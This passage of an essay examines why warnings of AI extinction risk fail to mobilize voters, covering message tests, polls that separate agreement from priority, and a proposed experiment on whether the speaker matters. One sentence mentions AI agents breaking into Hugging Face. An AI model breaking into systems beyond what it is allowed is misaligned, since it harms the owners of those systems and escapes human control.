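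The test also measured what people said would move them, without asking them to take any action. In the researchers' own focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling theme may therefore not produce the most letters to Congress.

Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to act on AI risk. They also want governments to address the risk of extinction, and they recommend talking about jobs and children because they think it will create demand for rules that reduce all the risks. This makes it less likely that they designed the test to embarrass people who warn of extinction. But concern about jobs may not lead to the rules they want. A voter worried about her job may support retraining or a tax on automation, neither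 of which would keep a dangerous system under control.

The test took place nine months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, when a message about uncontrolled AI could refer only to the future or to experiments. Such a message might score higher now that it can describe a real break-in.

### Agreement without priority

In *The Argument*'s poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. 25% of all voters thought humanity could go extinct but did not rank AI as an important issue. By subtraction, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Because the figures are rounded, the true gap could be somewhat larger, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made little difference to how voters ranked it.

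Voters can be concerned about AI without naming it as a top issue. Suppose a voter rates her concern about prices at 9 out of 10, health care at 8 and AI at 7. She would tell a pollster that AI concerns her, but she wouldn't mention it if asked for her top two issues. If every voter were like her, polls would find that 100% were concerned about AI and 0% considered it a top-two issue. She might also think that extinction is likely only in several centuries, or that her vote can't prevent it. Either belief would be a reason to choose an issue on which her representative could make a difference by next year.

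How a question is asked affects the priority people give AI as much as it affects whether they agree with a statement. In a June 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. Public First, which conducted the survey, is unrelated to Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic supports. A third is far more than the 6% found when voters were asked which two issues mattered most to them, but the questions were different. The June survey also covered other countries, so the two figures don't show that AI had risen in importance or that Americans cared less about it than people elsewhere.

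Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilize people. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more with dangers that resemble something in their own lives. Their message test did not compare these explanations. The first two would imply little concern about extinction, which is hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's 73%. The third fits better, because people can sincerely call a danger serious even if it resembles nothing in their own lives.

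They also cite data showing that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the pause letter, the 2023 Statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Parents could imagine such a death in their own family, and it apparently prompted more interest in regulation than several warnings about human extinction had. But search counts miss people who follow the subject without looking it up, and the data end before the warnings of 2026.

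How highly voters rank an issue matters because politicians have limited time and usually give it to issues that could lose them votes. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Even support that broad may have little effect if almost nobody votes on the issue. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that officials and lobbyists mostly decide the outcome when the public gives an issue little attention. A poll that reports only agreement can therefore make a law seem much closer to passing than it is.

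### Who delivers the warning

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI extinction warning is more persuasive when it comes from a leading researcher, or when people learn that other experts agree. Existing experiments have varied the message instead. Hoes and Gilardi used unsigned headlines in 2024, and Hou and colleagues did not isolate the effect of a famous name. The evidence on whether the speaker matters is therefore mostly indirect.

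Some of the evidence comes from questions about pausing AI development. In the spring of 2023, YouGov tested three wordings. One mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the pause letter, and another added a short statement of opposition. Support was between 58% and 61% for all three. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about concrete dangers to jobs and children did better than appeals to consensus. Neither result covers the belief that AI could cause extinction, where most people have less personal experience to draw on and might rely more on experts.

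In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% said they trusted them a lot. This distrust could lead people to suspect a sales pitch when Dario Amodei warns about AI. It could also make his warning more believable, because an executive who criticizes his own industry appears to be speaking against his interests. A general question about trust does not measure which reaction is more common.

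The 2023 Statement is unusually well suited to testing whether a warning's effect depends on who gives it. Both Hinton and Sam Altman signed it, so an experimenter could truthfully attribute the same sentence to a prize-winning scientist or to the head of an AI company. One group of participants would read it with Hinton's name, a second with Altman's and a third with no name. A fourth would read about something unrelated, so that the experimenter could measure the effect of the warning itself.

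Within each of the first three groups, the experimenter would also vary what people read about expert opinion. Some would read nothing about it. Others would read that the median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The rest would read that researchers in the same survey were evenly split between wanting faster and slower progress. Both statements are true, so the experimenter would not have to deceive participants, and the comparison would show how much a journalist's choice between true facts affects readers' views.

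Participants should then answer separate questions about capability, timing, control and harm. The experimenter should also have them rank AI against other issues, offer them a real letter to send to their representative, and repeat the questions a month later.

Detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups, when about half of people agree, takes roughly 1,570 people in each group. Four groups would need about 6,300 people, or 9,400 if a third dropped out before the second survey. That would be enough to measure the effects of the speaker and of expert opinion, but probably not to tell whether expert agreement matters more when Altman is speaking than when Hinton is. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people for their headline experiments, so a study of this size is feasible.
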